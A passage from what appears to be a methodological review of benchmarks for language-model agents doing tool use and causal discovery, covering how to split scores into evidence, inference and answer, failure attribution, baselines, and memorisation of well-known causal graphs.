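Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, ran a large set of such substitutions. They gave three models school-level arithmetic problems, most of them with added sentences that were irrelevant or confusing. The only tool was a calculator. Each model worked under seven conditions:

| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
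| No tools, ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 90.72 | 91.40 | 85.44 |
| No tools, but the format of a tool-using prompt | 86.76 | 78.56 | 84.84 |
| Tool calls that return only a stub | 48.84 | 50.92 | 30.64 |
| Working tools | 76.60 | 75.76 | 52.08 |
| Working tools, one round of calls | 72.88 | 75.88 | 47.72 |
| Tool returns the correct answer | 82.24 | 93.40 | 89.20 |
| Working tools, distracting sentences removed | 76.00 | 79.72 | 52.48 |

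All three models did better without the calculator than with it. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the tool-calling procedure the "tool-use tax", and they split the total difference into three parts:

accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools = Δ(format) + Δ(protocol) + Δ(tool)

Each Δ is the change from one of the first four conditions to the next. For GPT-4.1-mini, the sum is

76.60 − 90.72 = −3.96 − 37.92 + 27.76 = −14.12

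The parts always add up to the total because the intermediate scores cancel out, whatever the causes are. The protocol term is especially hard to interpret. It is meant to measure the loss from having to make tool calls, but the stub also gives the model useless replies in the middle of a calculation, and a model that relies on them may fail for that reason alone. If so, the loss from the protocol is less than 37.92 points and the gain from the working calculator is smaller by the same amount, but the net loss is still 14.12 points.

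Zhang and colleagues also assigned each wrong answer to the first of the four conditions in which the model failed that problem. Of GPT-4.1-mini's 585 errors with working tools, 30.3% had already appeared without tools, 12.1% first appeared with the change of format, 44.6% with the stub, and 13.0% only with the working calculator. The stub's share is again hard to interpret, because GPT-4.1-mini failed 51% of all problems with the stub, so many of its errors would have fallen into that group by coincidence.

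An additional experiment supports part of the diagnosis more directly. The most common symptom was too few successful calculations by the agent. In the experiment, a small trained program sent Qwen3-4B back for another step whenever the model seemed to be stopping too early. Accuracy on a separate set of problems rose from 50.64% to 69.12%.

Incorrect tool outputs can hide a model's tendency to answer wrongly even when the output is correct. With working tools, the last tool output was correct in only 11 of Qwen3-4B's 1,198 errors. When the calculator always returned the right answer, accuracy rose from 52.08% to 89.20%, but the number of errors despite a correct last output rose to about 177.

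The substitution may have caused some of these errors. The calculator returned the solution to the whole problem even if the model had entered only an intermediate step. If a model enters 3 × 4 and gets 57, it has good reason to reject the output. In a causal test, it's therefore better to return the correct graph than the correct label, because a PC call is supposed to return a graph.

The drop in score from using tools also depends on the task. On questions that required searching several passages of text, working tools lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by only 0.62 points. None of the tasks involved causal discovery, where tools have a clearer advantage because a model can do school arithmetic without them but can't run the PC algorithm on a thousand rows of data. The three models are also well behind current ones, so the method is more useful to a tester than the percentages.

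Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, did a similar experiment with newer models. They removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of a set of database questions. The agent could recover these facts by asking a simulated colleague. When they supplied all the facts at the start, four models solved between 86.0% and 90.7% of the questions in up to three attempts. When the models had to ask for the missing facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5.3%.

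Some of this gap is by design, because Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that models could hardly ever solve without the missing facts. The more important finding is that the models often failed to ask for these facts. Even Claude Opus 4.6 obtained only 61.2% of them. A causal agent has a similar weakness if it labels S5 from PC's first graph without running the follow-up test that would have contradicted it. Its wrong label may look like poor reasoning, but the agent might have reasoned well if it had run the test.

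### Scoring the plan apart from the calculation

A tester can also separate the stages by asking for more than a final answer. CausalReasoningBenchmark does this for questions about the size of an effect. It has 174 questions on 139 real datasets, taken from 73 research papers and three textbooks. The model must submit an estimate with its standard error and a plan that names the general strategy, the cause, the outcome and the variables to adjust for. The benchmark scores the plan and the estimate separately.

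GPT-5.3, with Python available, chose the right strategy for 81.0% of the questions but got the whole plan right for 37.9%. On one question about gender quotas in parliaments and health spending, it chose the right strategy but did not adjust for any variables, while the reference plan adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country.

The drop from 81.0% to 37.9% is less dramatic than it sounds, because moderate error rates on individual checks combine into a high overall error rate, as they do in all-or-nothing scoring of statements. The plan has to pass six main checks, and GPT-5.3 passed each of them between 70.7% and 96.0% of the time. If its errors on the six checks were independent, it would pass all six on about 33% of the questions.

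Some of the errors may also be disagreements about terms. On 28 of the 44 questions that compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as narrow election winners and losers, GPT-5.3 chose the right strategy but called the result a "local average treatment effect", where the answer key has "conditional average treatment effect". Many textbooks use the first term for the effect at a cutoff. Accepting it would raise the share of fully correct plans to at most 54%.

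Another 24 errors come from a single dataset about home visits to families with young children. The model treated it as a randomised trial, although the description never says that the visits were random. The word "assignment" in the questions may have caused these errors. But the original programme was a randomised trial, and researchers later removed some of the families to create a harder problem, so the model may instead have recalled the original.

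The estimates were much better than the plans, falling within the reference solution's confidence interval for 83.3% of the questions. At least 79 of the 174 questions must therefore have had a faulty plan but an acceptable estimate, and a benchmark that scored only the estimate would have counted them as successes. Testers of causal-structure questions can likewise separate the reasoning from the answer by having the agent name the arrows or paths that support each label. For example, an agent that labels S4 "true" and cites A → B → D has treated a plain line as an arrow.

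### Letting a model assign the blame

Checking logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it, usually by having a language model read the log of a failed run and name the decisive step. They call this task *failure attribution*. Such a system first needs a list of possible errors, and existing lists differ in what they cover. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) compares several of them in a review of 27 papers. The list from the ToolScan benchmark has seven types of tool-use error, including wrong argument values, invented function names and invalid output formats. None of the seven covers an agent that makes a correct call but misreads the result, as in S4. Another list, for software that agents reach over the web, has a separate category for misinterpreted outputs.

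The second requirement is a set of logs in which people have already marked the decisive step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls such labels costly and often ambiguous, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how ambiguous they can be. Three experts independently read 289 logs from cooperating agents and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert.

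In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, for instance when experts disagree about whether the agents should have searched the web first. They blame the poor results of earlier systems on answer keys that allow only one decisive step. When they compared the models' rankings of suspicious steps with the experts' combined ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer logs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and random guessing scored 0.13.

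That is clearly better than chance, but a ranking score gives partial credit, so it can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures from earlier studies. The experts may also have disagreed simply because they received no common standard for a correct run, or because some of them missed things.

Scores have been low when only one step counts as correct. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) was the first large benchmark of this kind, and the best method on it found the decisive step in about 14% of cases, according to Shah. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 reached 18.15% accuracy from the log alone.

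Their own system converts the log into a graph of steps, then checks it for one type of error at a time. One check is whether a tool call matches the purpose the agent stated just before it. This should catch an agent that says it will hold ice fixed but then passes the variable for roadworks. On the same benchmark, the system found the decisive step in up to 77.78% of logs from automatically generated groups of agents, but in at most 34.48% of logs from hand-built groups.

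Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-MFA*, give the most detailed picture of current models. They collected 270 failed runs in which agents operated a computer or carried out household tasks in a simulation. For each run, a model had to locate the earliest error that contributed to the failure, classify it, cite evidence and describe how the error spread. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the log, got these scores out of 100:

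| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Locating the source error | 39.26 |
| Classifying it | 35.56 |
| Citing evidence | 75.71 |
| Tracing its consequences | 40.57 |
| Overall | 45.51 |

These scores include partial credit, so they are not percentages of correct answers. If the error is at step 10, a system that names step 11 gets 25 points for location, and one that names steps 10 and 11 gets 50. For classification, GPT-5.6 Sol named the right stage in 53% of the runs, the right type of mistake in 33%, and both in 23%.

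A convincing explanation is a poor reason for a grader to accept an automatic diagnosis, because models can quote the log accurately and still blame the wrong step. They had a similar problem when tracing the consequences of an error. The log supported most of the links that GPT-5.6 Sol described (84.92 out of 100), but these links hardly ever matched those in the reference (an F1 of 2.91). GPT-5.6 Sol also helped to judge the evidence and the links, so it may have been lenient with its own answers.

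Causal-structure questions are an easier case. A program can settle questions 3 and 4 using the answer key and the tool key, and simple checks of the output and the recorded label settle most of questions 2 and 5. Only question 1 regularly needs judgement, for example about whether a certain independence test suits the data. A tester who wants a language model to answer question 1 can first try the model on logs with known faults. Bi and colleagues created such logs by inserting an error into successful runs that made them fail. Their system found the step with the error in at most 54.13% of cases. In a causal test, the tester could swap two arguments in some of the calls, then count both the swaps the model misses and the correct calls it marks as wrong.

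## Grading agents that gather their own evidence

So far the agent has worked from evidence that someone else collected. Some tests instead let it decide what to measure and which experiments to run. The agent may then answer wrongly because it didn't run an experiment it needed. The tester also can't write the data key in advance, because the key depends on which data the agent collects.

Suppose the agent can watch ordinary mornings, have the road salted every night for a while, or have all roadworks cancelled. With unlimited data of each kind, a perfect analyst would label the six statements about the bus as follows:

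| Evidence gathered | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted mornings only | uncertain | uncertain | false | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain |
| Ordinary mornings only | uncertain | true | false | uncertain | true | false |
| Ordinary mornings, and mornings without roadworks | uncertain | true | false | uncertain | true | false |
| Ordinary and salted mornings | true | true | false | true | true | false |

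The agent learns little from salted mornings alone, because there is never any ice and so it can't compare icy mornings with ice-free ones. If it also has data from ordinary mornings, it can determine the full causal structure. As before, cancelling the roadworks adds no information.

### Scoring evidence, inference and answer separately

An agent that only watches ordinary mornings and labels S1 (frost directly causes ice) "uncertain" has drawn the right conclusion from its data. But it could have found out. A single score can't express both facts, so the grader needs three:

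1. **Evidence.** Derive the data key from the experiments the agent actually ran. Count the statements it settles as true or false, and divide by the number that the best experiments within the budget would have settled.
2. **Inference.** Compare the agent's labels with that data key.
3. **Final answer.** Compare the agent's labels with those that the best experiments would have supported. In the bus example, these are the labels in the hidden-graph key.

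Here are three agents that label S2, S3, S5 and S6 correctly and differ only on S1 and S4 (frost directly or indirectly delays the bus):

| Mornings studied | Label for S1 and S4 | Evidence | Inference | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | uncertain | 4/6 | 6/6 | 4/6 |
| Ordinary and salted | uncertain | 6/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Ordinary | true | 4/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |

The first two agents give identical answers, but one needs to run more experiments and the other needs to interpret its results more accurately. The third agent has a perfect final score, but a third of that score came from guesses.

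When a sample is small, the grader can use the tool key for the second score, as before, and treat the sample size as a fault in the evidence. Splitting the second score in two also helps, with one part for whether the agent ran the right comparison and another for whether it read the result correctly. For example, an agent may fail the first part because it has data on both kinds of mornings but never compares how often frost occurred in each.

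The grader can score the agent's choice of experiment separately, based on what the agent knew at the time, to avoid penalising a sensible choice for a disappointing result. Two graphs still fit the data from the ordinary mornings. Setting frost or ice would tell them apart, but setting roadworks or lateness would not, so an agent that sets one of these four variables at random picks a useful experiment half the time. For larger graphs, the grader can calculate how many of the remaining graphs each possible experiment would rule out on average, then compare the agent's choice with the best one and with a random one.

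### ACED

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, built two tests from hidden causal models. In ACED-REPAIR, the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and the agent must recommend a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls, measure 26 signals, and run 15 experiments on 400 units each. The names are realistic, but each control's causal role is assigned at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little.

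Each of these hidden worlds contains one of nine traps for an agent that trusts correlations. In one, the agent has to move a control in the opposite direction from what the correlation suggests. In another, a control improves the reported output but not the true output, which the agent never sees.

The score for a fix is the share of the best possible improvement that it achieves:

B = max(0, (U(fix) − U(no change)) / (U(best fix) − U(no change)))

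U is the average true output. The fix passes if B is at least 0.9. The agent must also explain the failure by naming a signal that reveals the hidden cause, the signals that are merely correlated with the output, and the direction in which each effective control works. A world is accepted only if the fix passes and the explanation scores at least 0.8.

On 54 worlds, GPT-6 Astra had the highest acceptance rate, 43%. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%, and three of the 12 models had no world accepted. The simulator can grade every setting the agent tried as if it were the final recommendation, so Chen and colleagues could trace how far each run got. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached each milestone, using each model's first attempt:

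| Model | Tested an effective control alone | In the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended one | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered, but in half of their runs they never found the right dose or combination. Claude Opus 5.5 often failed to find a control that mattered. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

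The milestones show where a run stopped but not why. Chen and colleagues note that only further experiments could distinguish poor causal reasoning from poor statistics or a poor search. Limited memory is another possible cause of failure, because the agent normally sees only its last result and its own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the whole conversation, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%.

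In ACED-REPAIR, a simple script fixed about 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, tested the top three in both directions and then adjusted the dose, but it couldn't explain its fixes well. A working fix is therefore weak evidence of causal understanding, which is a good reason to require an explanation too.

The second test, ACED-QUERY, specifies what the agent must find out. One part consists of yes/no questions, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these correctly with at least one version of the agent software. Answering a causal question evidently takes different skills from working out which question to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100% on the questions but had only 2% of its repairs accepted. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored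 between 62% and 94% on the questions, depending on the software.

ACED-QUERY also includes ten questions in which the agent must list all the causes or all the effects of a variable. The correct list is empty for seven of them, so an agent that always returns an empty list would score 70% on these questions.

### The evidence ledger

For ACED-QUERY, Chen and colleagues keep an *evidence ledger*. A language model reads each turn of a run and marks it as strong evidence if the agent computed the right quantity, had adequate data, and got a result that supports the correct answer. Let S = 1 if a run contains at least one such turn, and C = 1 if its final answer is correct. The ledger then gives three rates:

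- acquisition = Pr(S = 1)
- retention = Pr(C = 1 | S = 1)
- ignored evidence = Pr(S = 1 | C = 0)

In runs without a turn limit, retention was 91%, yet 35% of the failed runs had obtained strong evidence and still ended with a wrong answer. These figures sound contradictory, but they describe the same runs as shares of different totals. With invented numbers for 100 runs:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
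|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 73 | 7 |
| No strong evidence | 7 | 13 |

Retention is 73/80, or 91%, so agents seldom answer wrongly when they have strong evidence. Ignored evidence is still 7/20, or 35%, because most runs succeed and those 7 errors make up a large share of the 20 failures. The ledger omits the rate of right answers among runs without strong evidence, which is also 7/20 in this table. That rate is worth adding because it shows how often the agent guessed well or relied on something other than its data.

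The ledger counts evidence as strong only if it supports the correct answer, so a well-designed experiment with an unlucky sample doesn't qualify. The model that marked the turns agreed with a human on 85% of a sample of 48 (kappa 0.69), so some evidence marked "ignored" may have been mislabeled.

### Causal Discovery Bench

In Causal Discovery Bench, the agent must find the direct causes of one outcome and estimate how strong their effects are. It pays for each row of data, and experimental rows cost more than observational ones. The important skill is running a *controlled experiment*, which changes one variable while holding the others fixed. For S3, the agent would vary frost while holding ice and roadworks fixed.

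Liu and colleagues collected 6,727 runs from 13 models. In the 3,802 runs where all effects were linear, they attributed 94.4% of the errors to experimental design. The figure for nonlinear effects was 84.5%. These percentages depend heavily on two rules for assigning errors, so they may not mean that agents can interpret evidence but can't gather it.

The first rule is that the levels apply in order. An agent must design an experiment that isolates an effect, test every candidate variable, use enough data, and resolve any conflicting results. Each error is counted at the first level the agent failed, and the first three levels all count as experimental design. The figure therefore provides little evidence of how well agents would have interpreted the evidence they never gathered.

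The second rule is that only experiments count as evidence. The simulated systems have no hidden common causes, so an agent could also identify the direct causes from observational data, by a regression that adjusts for the right variables. Liu and colleagues ran this analysis on the rows the agents had already bought and gave the agents credit wherever it produced the right answer:

| Where the error arose | Only experiments count (%) | Observations count too (%) |
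|---|---|---|
| Never tested the variable | 62.3 | 19.2 |
| Tested it without holding the others fixed | 20.5 | 1.0 |
| Used too little data | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Had the evidence but didn't draw the right answer | 2.4 | 65.0 |
| Submitted with the matter unresolved | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| First three rows together | 94.0 | 31.3 |

(The total is 94.0% rather than 94.4% because some runs had no stored rows.) In 2,298 of the 2,862 linear runs with stored observations (80%), the agent had enough data to identify the direct causes but failed to do the analysis.

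Liu and colleagues call the second column an upper bound on the effect of leaving observations out, because it counts work the agents never did as done. That is fair, but the first column isn't neutral either. In most of the errors that move between the columns, the agent had a usable table but never ran the regression, so it neither failed to gather data nor misread a result. This is a call error in the previous section's terms, and the obvious remedy is a statistical tool.

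The benchmark's own experiments support this reading. When the agent had no tools, a budget 125 times larger raised the share of runs with exactly the right set of causes from 17% to 78%. With four basic statistical tools, the agent exceeded 78% on the smallest budget. In a smaller comparison, a script that used only observational data was right in at least 98.7% of trials, while six models were right in a combined 16 of 48 runs, usually with larger budgets. These shortcuts would be less reliable in a system with hidden common causes, where only an experiment might give the right answer.

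Another test supports the original diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received finished experiments for 15 systems. It found exactly the right causes in 14 systems when the experiments held the other variables fixed, and in nine when they did not. Good evidence therefore seems to be enough for this model to find the right causes, although 15 systems is a small sample. The second result shows that the model also struggled to notice when evidence was inadequate.

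Claude Sonnet 4.6 also accounts for most of the errors behind the overall figure, with 2,876 attributed errors. The next model in the breakdown, GPT-5.6 Terra, had 134, of which 85.8% fell in the first three levels. The 94.4% therefore mostly reflects the performance of one older model. Some newer models run controlled experiments unprompted, and the strongest of them, GPT-6 Astra, found the exact set of causes in every run of one comparison.

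Written instructions can teach models to run controlled experiments, to some extent. Given a five-step procedure, three models went from running none to running between 2.7 and 4.5 per run, but their success rates of 87%, 73% and 40% were still lower than GPT-6 Astra's. Grading only the final answer can also overstate how well a model investigated. In one comparison, the two weakest models settled only 2% and 5% of the candidate variables by experiment, yet they named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of runs.

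### CausaLab

In the CausaLab result mentioned earlier, GPT-5.2-high predicted a crystal's frequency correctly 92% of the time from observation alone, with an edge F1 of 0.471. Yang and colleagues' detailed scores help explain this result. Precision was 1.000 and recall 0.316, so every edge the agent drew was correct, but it left out about two thirds of the true edges. It found all the edges into the frequency and the right strength for each.

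The agent had therefore worked out only the part of the mechanism that the prediction required and left the rest blank. This may have been sensible. According to the instructions, frequency changes only as a consequence of the other properties, so any arrow between frequency and another property must point to frequency. Observation may not settle the direction of other arrows, and the required answer format doesn't allow links without a direction. An agent that omits a link because it can't determine the direction loses as much recall as one that overlooked the link. If the format allowed undirected links and the grader compared the graph with the correct equivalence class, the score would distinguish these two cases.

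CausaLab's more worrying result is that agents stop too early. GPT-5-mini left about half of its experiments unused whether it succeeded or failed, so the unused experiments alone don't explain the failures. But when it failed, its final hypothesis often contradicted measurements it had already made. Yang and colleagues added a step that had the agent check its hypothesis against all its data before answering. On graphs with four variables, correct predictions rose from 24 to 30 out of 50 cases (48% to 60%). Each case was run only once, so some of that gain could be luck, but the check takes little extra computation. It resembles the direct tests that cast doubt on A → B ← D ← C in the bus example.

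When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of interventions, its predictions on the four-variable graphs improved from 48% to 90% correct, but the F1 of its arrows fell from 0.793 to 0.728. Better experiments had a different effect in Causal Discovery Bench, possibly because the tasks differ. A controlled experiment directly shows whether one variable affects the outcome, while finding a whole graph requires the agent to combine the results of several interventions.

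### CausalGame

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGame*, a different group from the one behind ACED, deliberately give the agent misleading evidence. The agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, and it can test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design. The 14 scenarios contain three kinds of bias:

- **Selection bias.** The agent can inspect the damage only on drones that came back.
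- **Hidden common causes.** In some scenarios, an unseen mission zone determines both a drone's altitude and the electromagnetic interference that brings it down, so altitude seems to matter.
- **Measurement error.** Some readings are noisy.

In one group of scenarios, a drone's working antenna gives off signals that attract the enemy, so the best design leaves the antenna unprotected and lets storms destroy it early. Past records wrongly suggest that a well-protected antenna helps drones survive. A careful agent would begin by checking the records. In an example from Chen and colleagues, every drone in the archive survived because the archive lists only survivors. When the agent flies the same design again, 40% of the drones survive.

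The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached an average survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 49.0% for submitting the original design unchanged and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. The selection bias did mislead the models, since removing it from the two basic scenarios raised their average from 63.8% to 72.5%. The test did not include GPT-6 or the latest Claude models.

The average also includes two scenarios in which conditions change between the test flights and the final mission. In one of them, according to CausalGame's *Documentation*, the best design in testing becomes a bad one. Every model did poorly on both. In a version of the game where models write code instead of calling tools, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 67.6% overall but 74.1% without these two scenarios, just below the usual winning threshold of 75%. One agent learned of such a change only because the software had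 leaked the scenario's name. If nothing in the test flights reveals the change, even a perfect analyst could fail, and scores on these scenarios are weak evidence about causal reasoning.

Language-model judges also grade the agent's written explanation, with 11 of 16 points for causal reasoning. Few agents described the true mechanism. According to the paper's abstract, only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. According to its detailed analysis, 87–92% scored zero on the separate causal criteria, which would leave 8–13% with some credit on each.

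This part of the grading measures what an agent wrote, which may leave out information the agent had. The score for "experimental design" has the same limitation, because it depends on whether the report cites specific numbers, not on which designs the agent chose to test. The judges classified 68.4% of the tool-using sessions as "No Engagement", although every agent had to test at least one design.

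Looking directly at the designs is more informative. In the antenna scenarios, agents tried at most two values for at least one part in 74.4% of sessions. In 9.7% of sessions, they tried the correct low level of antenna protection but later submitted a high one. Noise may explain some of these switches, which otherwise look like ignored evidence. If an agent splits its 200 drones into ten equal batches, a survival rate near 70% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the better design could easily have looked worse.

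### What the four benchmarks count as success

| Benchmark | Main measure of success | Check on the causal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ACED-REPAIR | a fix with at least 90% of the possible benefit | required for acceptance |
| Causal Discovery Bench | exactly the right direct causes | the answer is itself a causal claim |
| CausaLab | the right frequency for a new crystal | separate score for the graph |
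| CausalGame | share of drones that survive | separate score for the written report |

Suppose an agent discovers that salting the road makes the bus punctual, but also wrongly reports frost as a direct cause of lateness. Its fix would pass in ACED-REPAIR, and a similar success would win in CausalGame. In Causal Discovery Bench, the agent would fail outright. In CausaLab, it could still predict lateness well, because frost adds nothing to a prediction that already uses ice, but it would lose a few points for the extra arrow from frost to lateness.

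In all four benchmarks, agents often got a good result without a correct causal account. In ACED and Causal Discovery Bench, weaker models also rarely changed just one variable at a time. The benchmarks differ most on whether agents used the evidence they had. Agents nearly always used it in ACED-REPAIR, but they contradicted their own data in CausaLab's failed runs. In Causal Discovery Bench, whether they used it depends on the counting rule.

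Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of having evidence. In ACED-REPAIR, an agent that runs a working fix sees the output recover, so it has little left to infer. The ACED ledger counts evidence only if the agent has computed the right quantity. The second column of the Causal Discovery Bench table counts any data, analysed or not, from which a competent analyst could have found the answer. Under the last definition, agents will always appear to waste more evidence than under the first two, even in the same runs.

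Skill at choosing experiments may also depend on the setting. In the nonlinear part of Causal Discovery Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro did a median of 12 controlled experiments per run and had the second-lowest error among models without guidance. In ACED-REPAIR, where it had more controls to search and only its own notes to rely on, it ran a working fix in 6% of worlds.

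## Deciding whether a score can be trusted

Suppose an agent labels 600 statements about 100 causal graphs and gets 80% right. That score means little until the tester knows what a program with no causal ability would score on the same test, whether names or wording revealed the answers, and how much the score would change with different graphs or in another run.

### Four baselines

| Baseline | What it means if the baseline scores nearly as well as the agent |
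|---|---|
| The same label for every statement | The labels are too unbalanced for accuracy to mean much |
| A random graph | The scoring method rewards guesses |
| The same agent without data or tools | The questions give answers away, or the agent makes little use of its data |
| A classical algorithm on the same data | The language model adds little to its tools |

For a test made of statements, the last baseline takes almost no extra work, because the tester only has to score the tool key against the data key. In the earlier example with 100 statements, this baseline gets 75 right and the agent gets 70, so the agent's reading of PC's results lowered the score.

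ACED provides a good example of the other two comparisons. Chen and colleagues had each model answer ACED-QUERY's main questions without any data, and the models got between 38% and 58% right. GPT-6 Astra scored 45% this way. With data it scored between 41% and 77%, depending on the agent software, so one version of the software gave it no visible benefit from the data. (The runs without data used a larger set of questions, so small differences mean little.)

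The classical baseline should be the strongest one the tester can easily build, because a weak baseline can make a language model look impressive. The best agent scored 94%, while four simple rules for choosing experiments scored only 7% to 13% on the same questions. But a program that chose its experiments to suit the question scored 96%.

### A benchmark that tests itself

Deb and colleagues examined their Active Causal Discovery Benchmark as critically as they examined the agents, which makes it useful here. The benchmark has 48 hidden graphs with four to seven variables each. The agent receives 15 to 50 rows of data, can set one variable at a time, a limited number of times, and then submits a graph.

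PC is tested under the same rules. After its usual run, it picks the variable with the most undirected lines, sets that variable to a high value, and draws an arrow from it to each neighbour whose average changes. A random baseline uses no data. It puts the variables in a random order, picks a number of arrows at random, and draws that many arrows, each from an earlier variable to a later one.

The last two rows of this table are not from the benchmark, but they follow from the number of variables and arrows at each level:

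| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Directed F1 (%) | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with simple interventions | 66.9 | 32.8 | 42.7 | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 7.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with statistical tools | 46.0 | 22.7 | 28.0 | 8.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 9.27 |
| GPT-5.4 with statistical tools | 48.0 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 6.58 |
| Random graph | 35.0 | 25.0 | 23.6 | 8.18 |
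| Arrows between all pairs, in random order | 29 | 50 | 36 | 9.6 |
| No arrows | undefined | 0 | 0 | 6.8 |

The best language model scores only eight F1 points above the random graph, and GPT-5.4 scores slightly below the random graph. Deb and colleagues therefore describe their results as an audit of the benchmark rather than evidence that language models can do active causal discovery. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

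**Why dense graphs help a guesser.** Let q be the share of pairs that the true graph links. A random graph that links half of all pairs includes each true link half the time, and it points the arrow the right way in half of those cases, so it finds a quarter of the true arrows. If there are M pairs, its expected F1 is

2 × (qM/4) / (M/2 + qM) = q / (1 + 2q)

Deb and colleagues found the same formula by fitting simulation results. The bus graph links three of its six pairs, so q is 0.5 and the expected F1 is 25%. If q were 0.1, the expected F1 would be 8%. In the benchmark, q ranges from 0.43 to 0.83. When Deb and colleagues tried sparser graphs, with q at most a third on every level except the easiest, the random baseline fell from 23.6% to 16.9%.

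Some ways of guessing score higher than random graphs, so it is worth calculating what the best guess would score under each measure. A program that orders the variables at random and draws an arrow between every pair has an expected F1 of q/(1 + q). On these graphs that averages 36%, which is more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved with interventions. If direction doesn't count, linking every pair scores 73%, compared with 62% for PC and at most 66% for the language models. SHD penalises the extra arrows, but on that measure Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores worse than an empty graph. PC with interventions is the only method in the table that beats every kind of guess on both F1 and SHD.

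PC draws few arrows, but most of them are right. Only 35% of the arrows Claude Sonnet 4.6 draws are right (its precision). That is slightly better than chance, since about 29% of randomly drawn arrows would be right on these graphs.

The random graph's precision is also 35%, which seems to contradict this. The figures are consistent if the benchmark counts a submission without arrows as 100% precise. That rule would also inflate the precision of PC, which was 82.6% without interventions, with a recall of only 10.0%. Anyone who reports precision averaged over graphs should therefore also report how many submissions had no arrows.

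In runs where the models had tools for correlations, partial correlations and Fisher's z, both models' F1 fell. They spent more turns on tests, intervened less and drew fewer arrows. The change was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the part of the benchmark without interventions, where its recall dropped from 34.5% to 12.5% and its precision rose from 38.9% to 76.9%. These new figures are close to those of the PC algorithm, which also relies on Fisher's z. With so few rows of data, Fisher's z often misses real dependences, so a model that relies on it will probably draw few arrows, as PC does.

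When the agents couldn't intervene, some of this caution was correct, because the data can't settle every causal direction. F1 therefore fell from 36.1% to 15.0% partly because it penalizes justified caution. The caution was less justified when the agents could intervene, yet with the statistical tools, both models scored 100% for efficient use of interventions. That score is the number of interventions an ideal experimenter needs divided by the number the agent used, capped at 100%, so an agent that never intervenes also scores 100%.

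### Names, order and memory

An agent that recognises a causal graph can answer questions about it without inferring its structure. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised popular causal graphs. Given only the dataset's name, the model listed all the variables of Alarm, a medical network. When also given the variable names, it reproduced every arrow in three small networks, Asia, Cancer and Earthquake.

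Correctly listing a network's variables from its title alone is stronger evidence of memorisation than correctly identifying its causal links. Common sense is enough to guess that a burglary sets off an alarm, but not to work out which variables a network called "Alarm" contains.

Srivastava and colleagues then used graphs from more recent papers. A method that relies only on a language model's answers had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference. The five experts who made the Alzheimer's graph disagreed about many of its arrows, which suggests that the graph is also harder.

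Renaming the variables helps only if the new names carry no meaning. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), several well-known networks, including Alarm and Asia, were still easy to identify under disguised names. A model can also use names to guess an arrow in a network it has never seen, such as the one between "unstable_cargo_loading" and "stability_loss".

*When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) reports that hiding which benchmark the variables came from reduced accuracy much less than attaching the descriptions to the wrong variables did. The models evidently used the variables' meanings, although the paper doesn't rule out familiarity with the benchmark or clues from the order of the variables.

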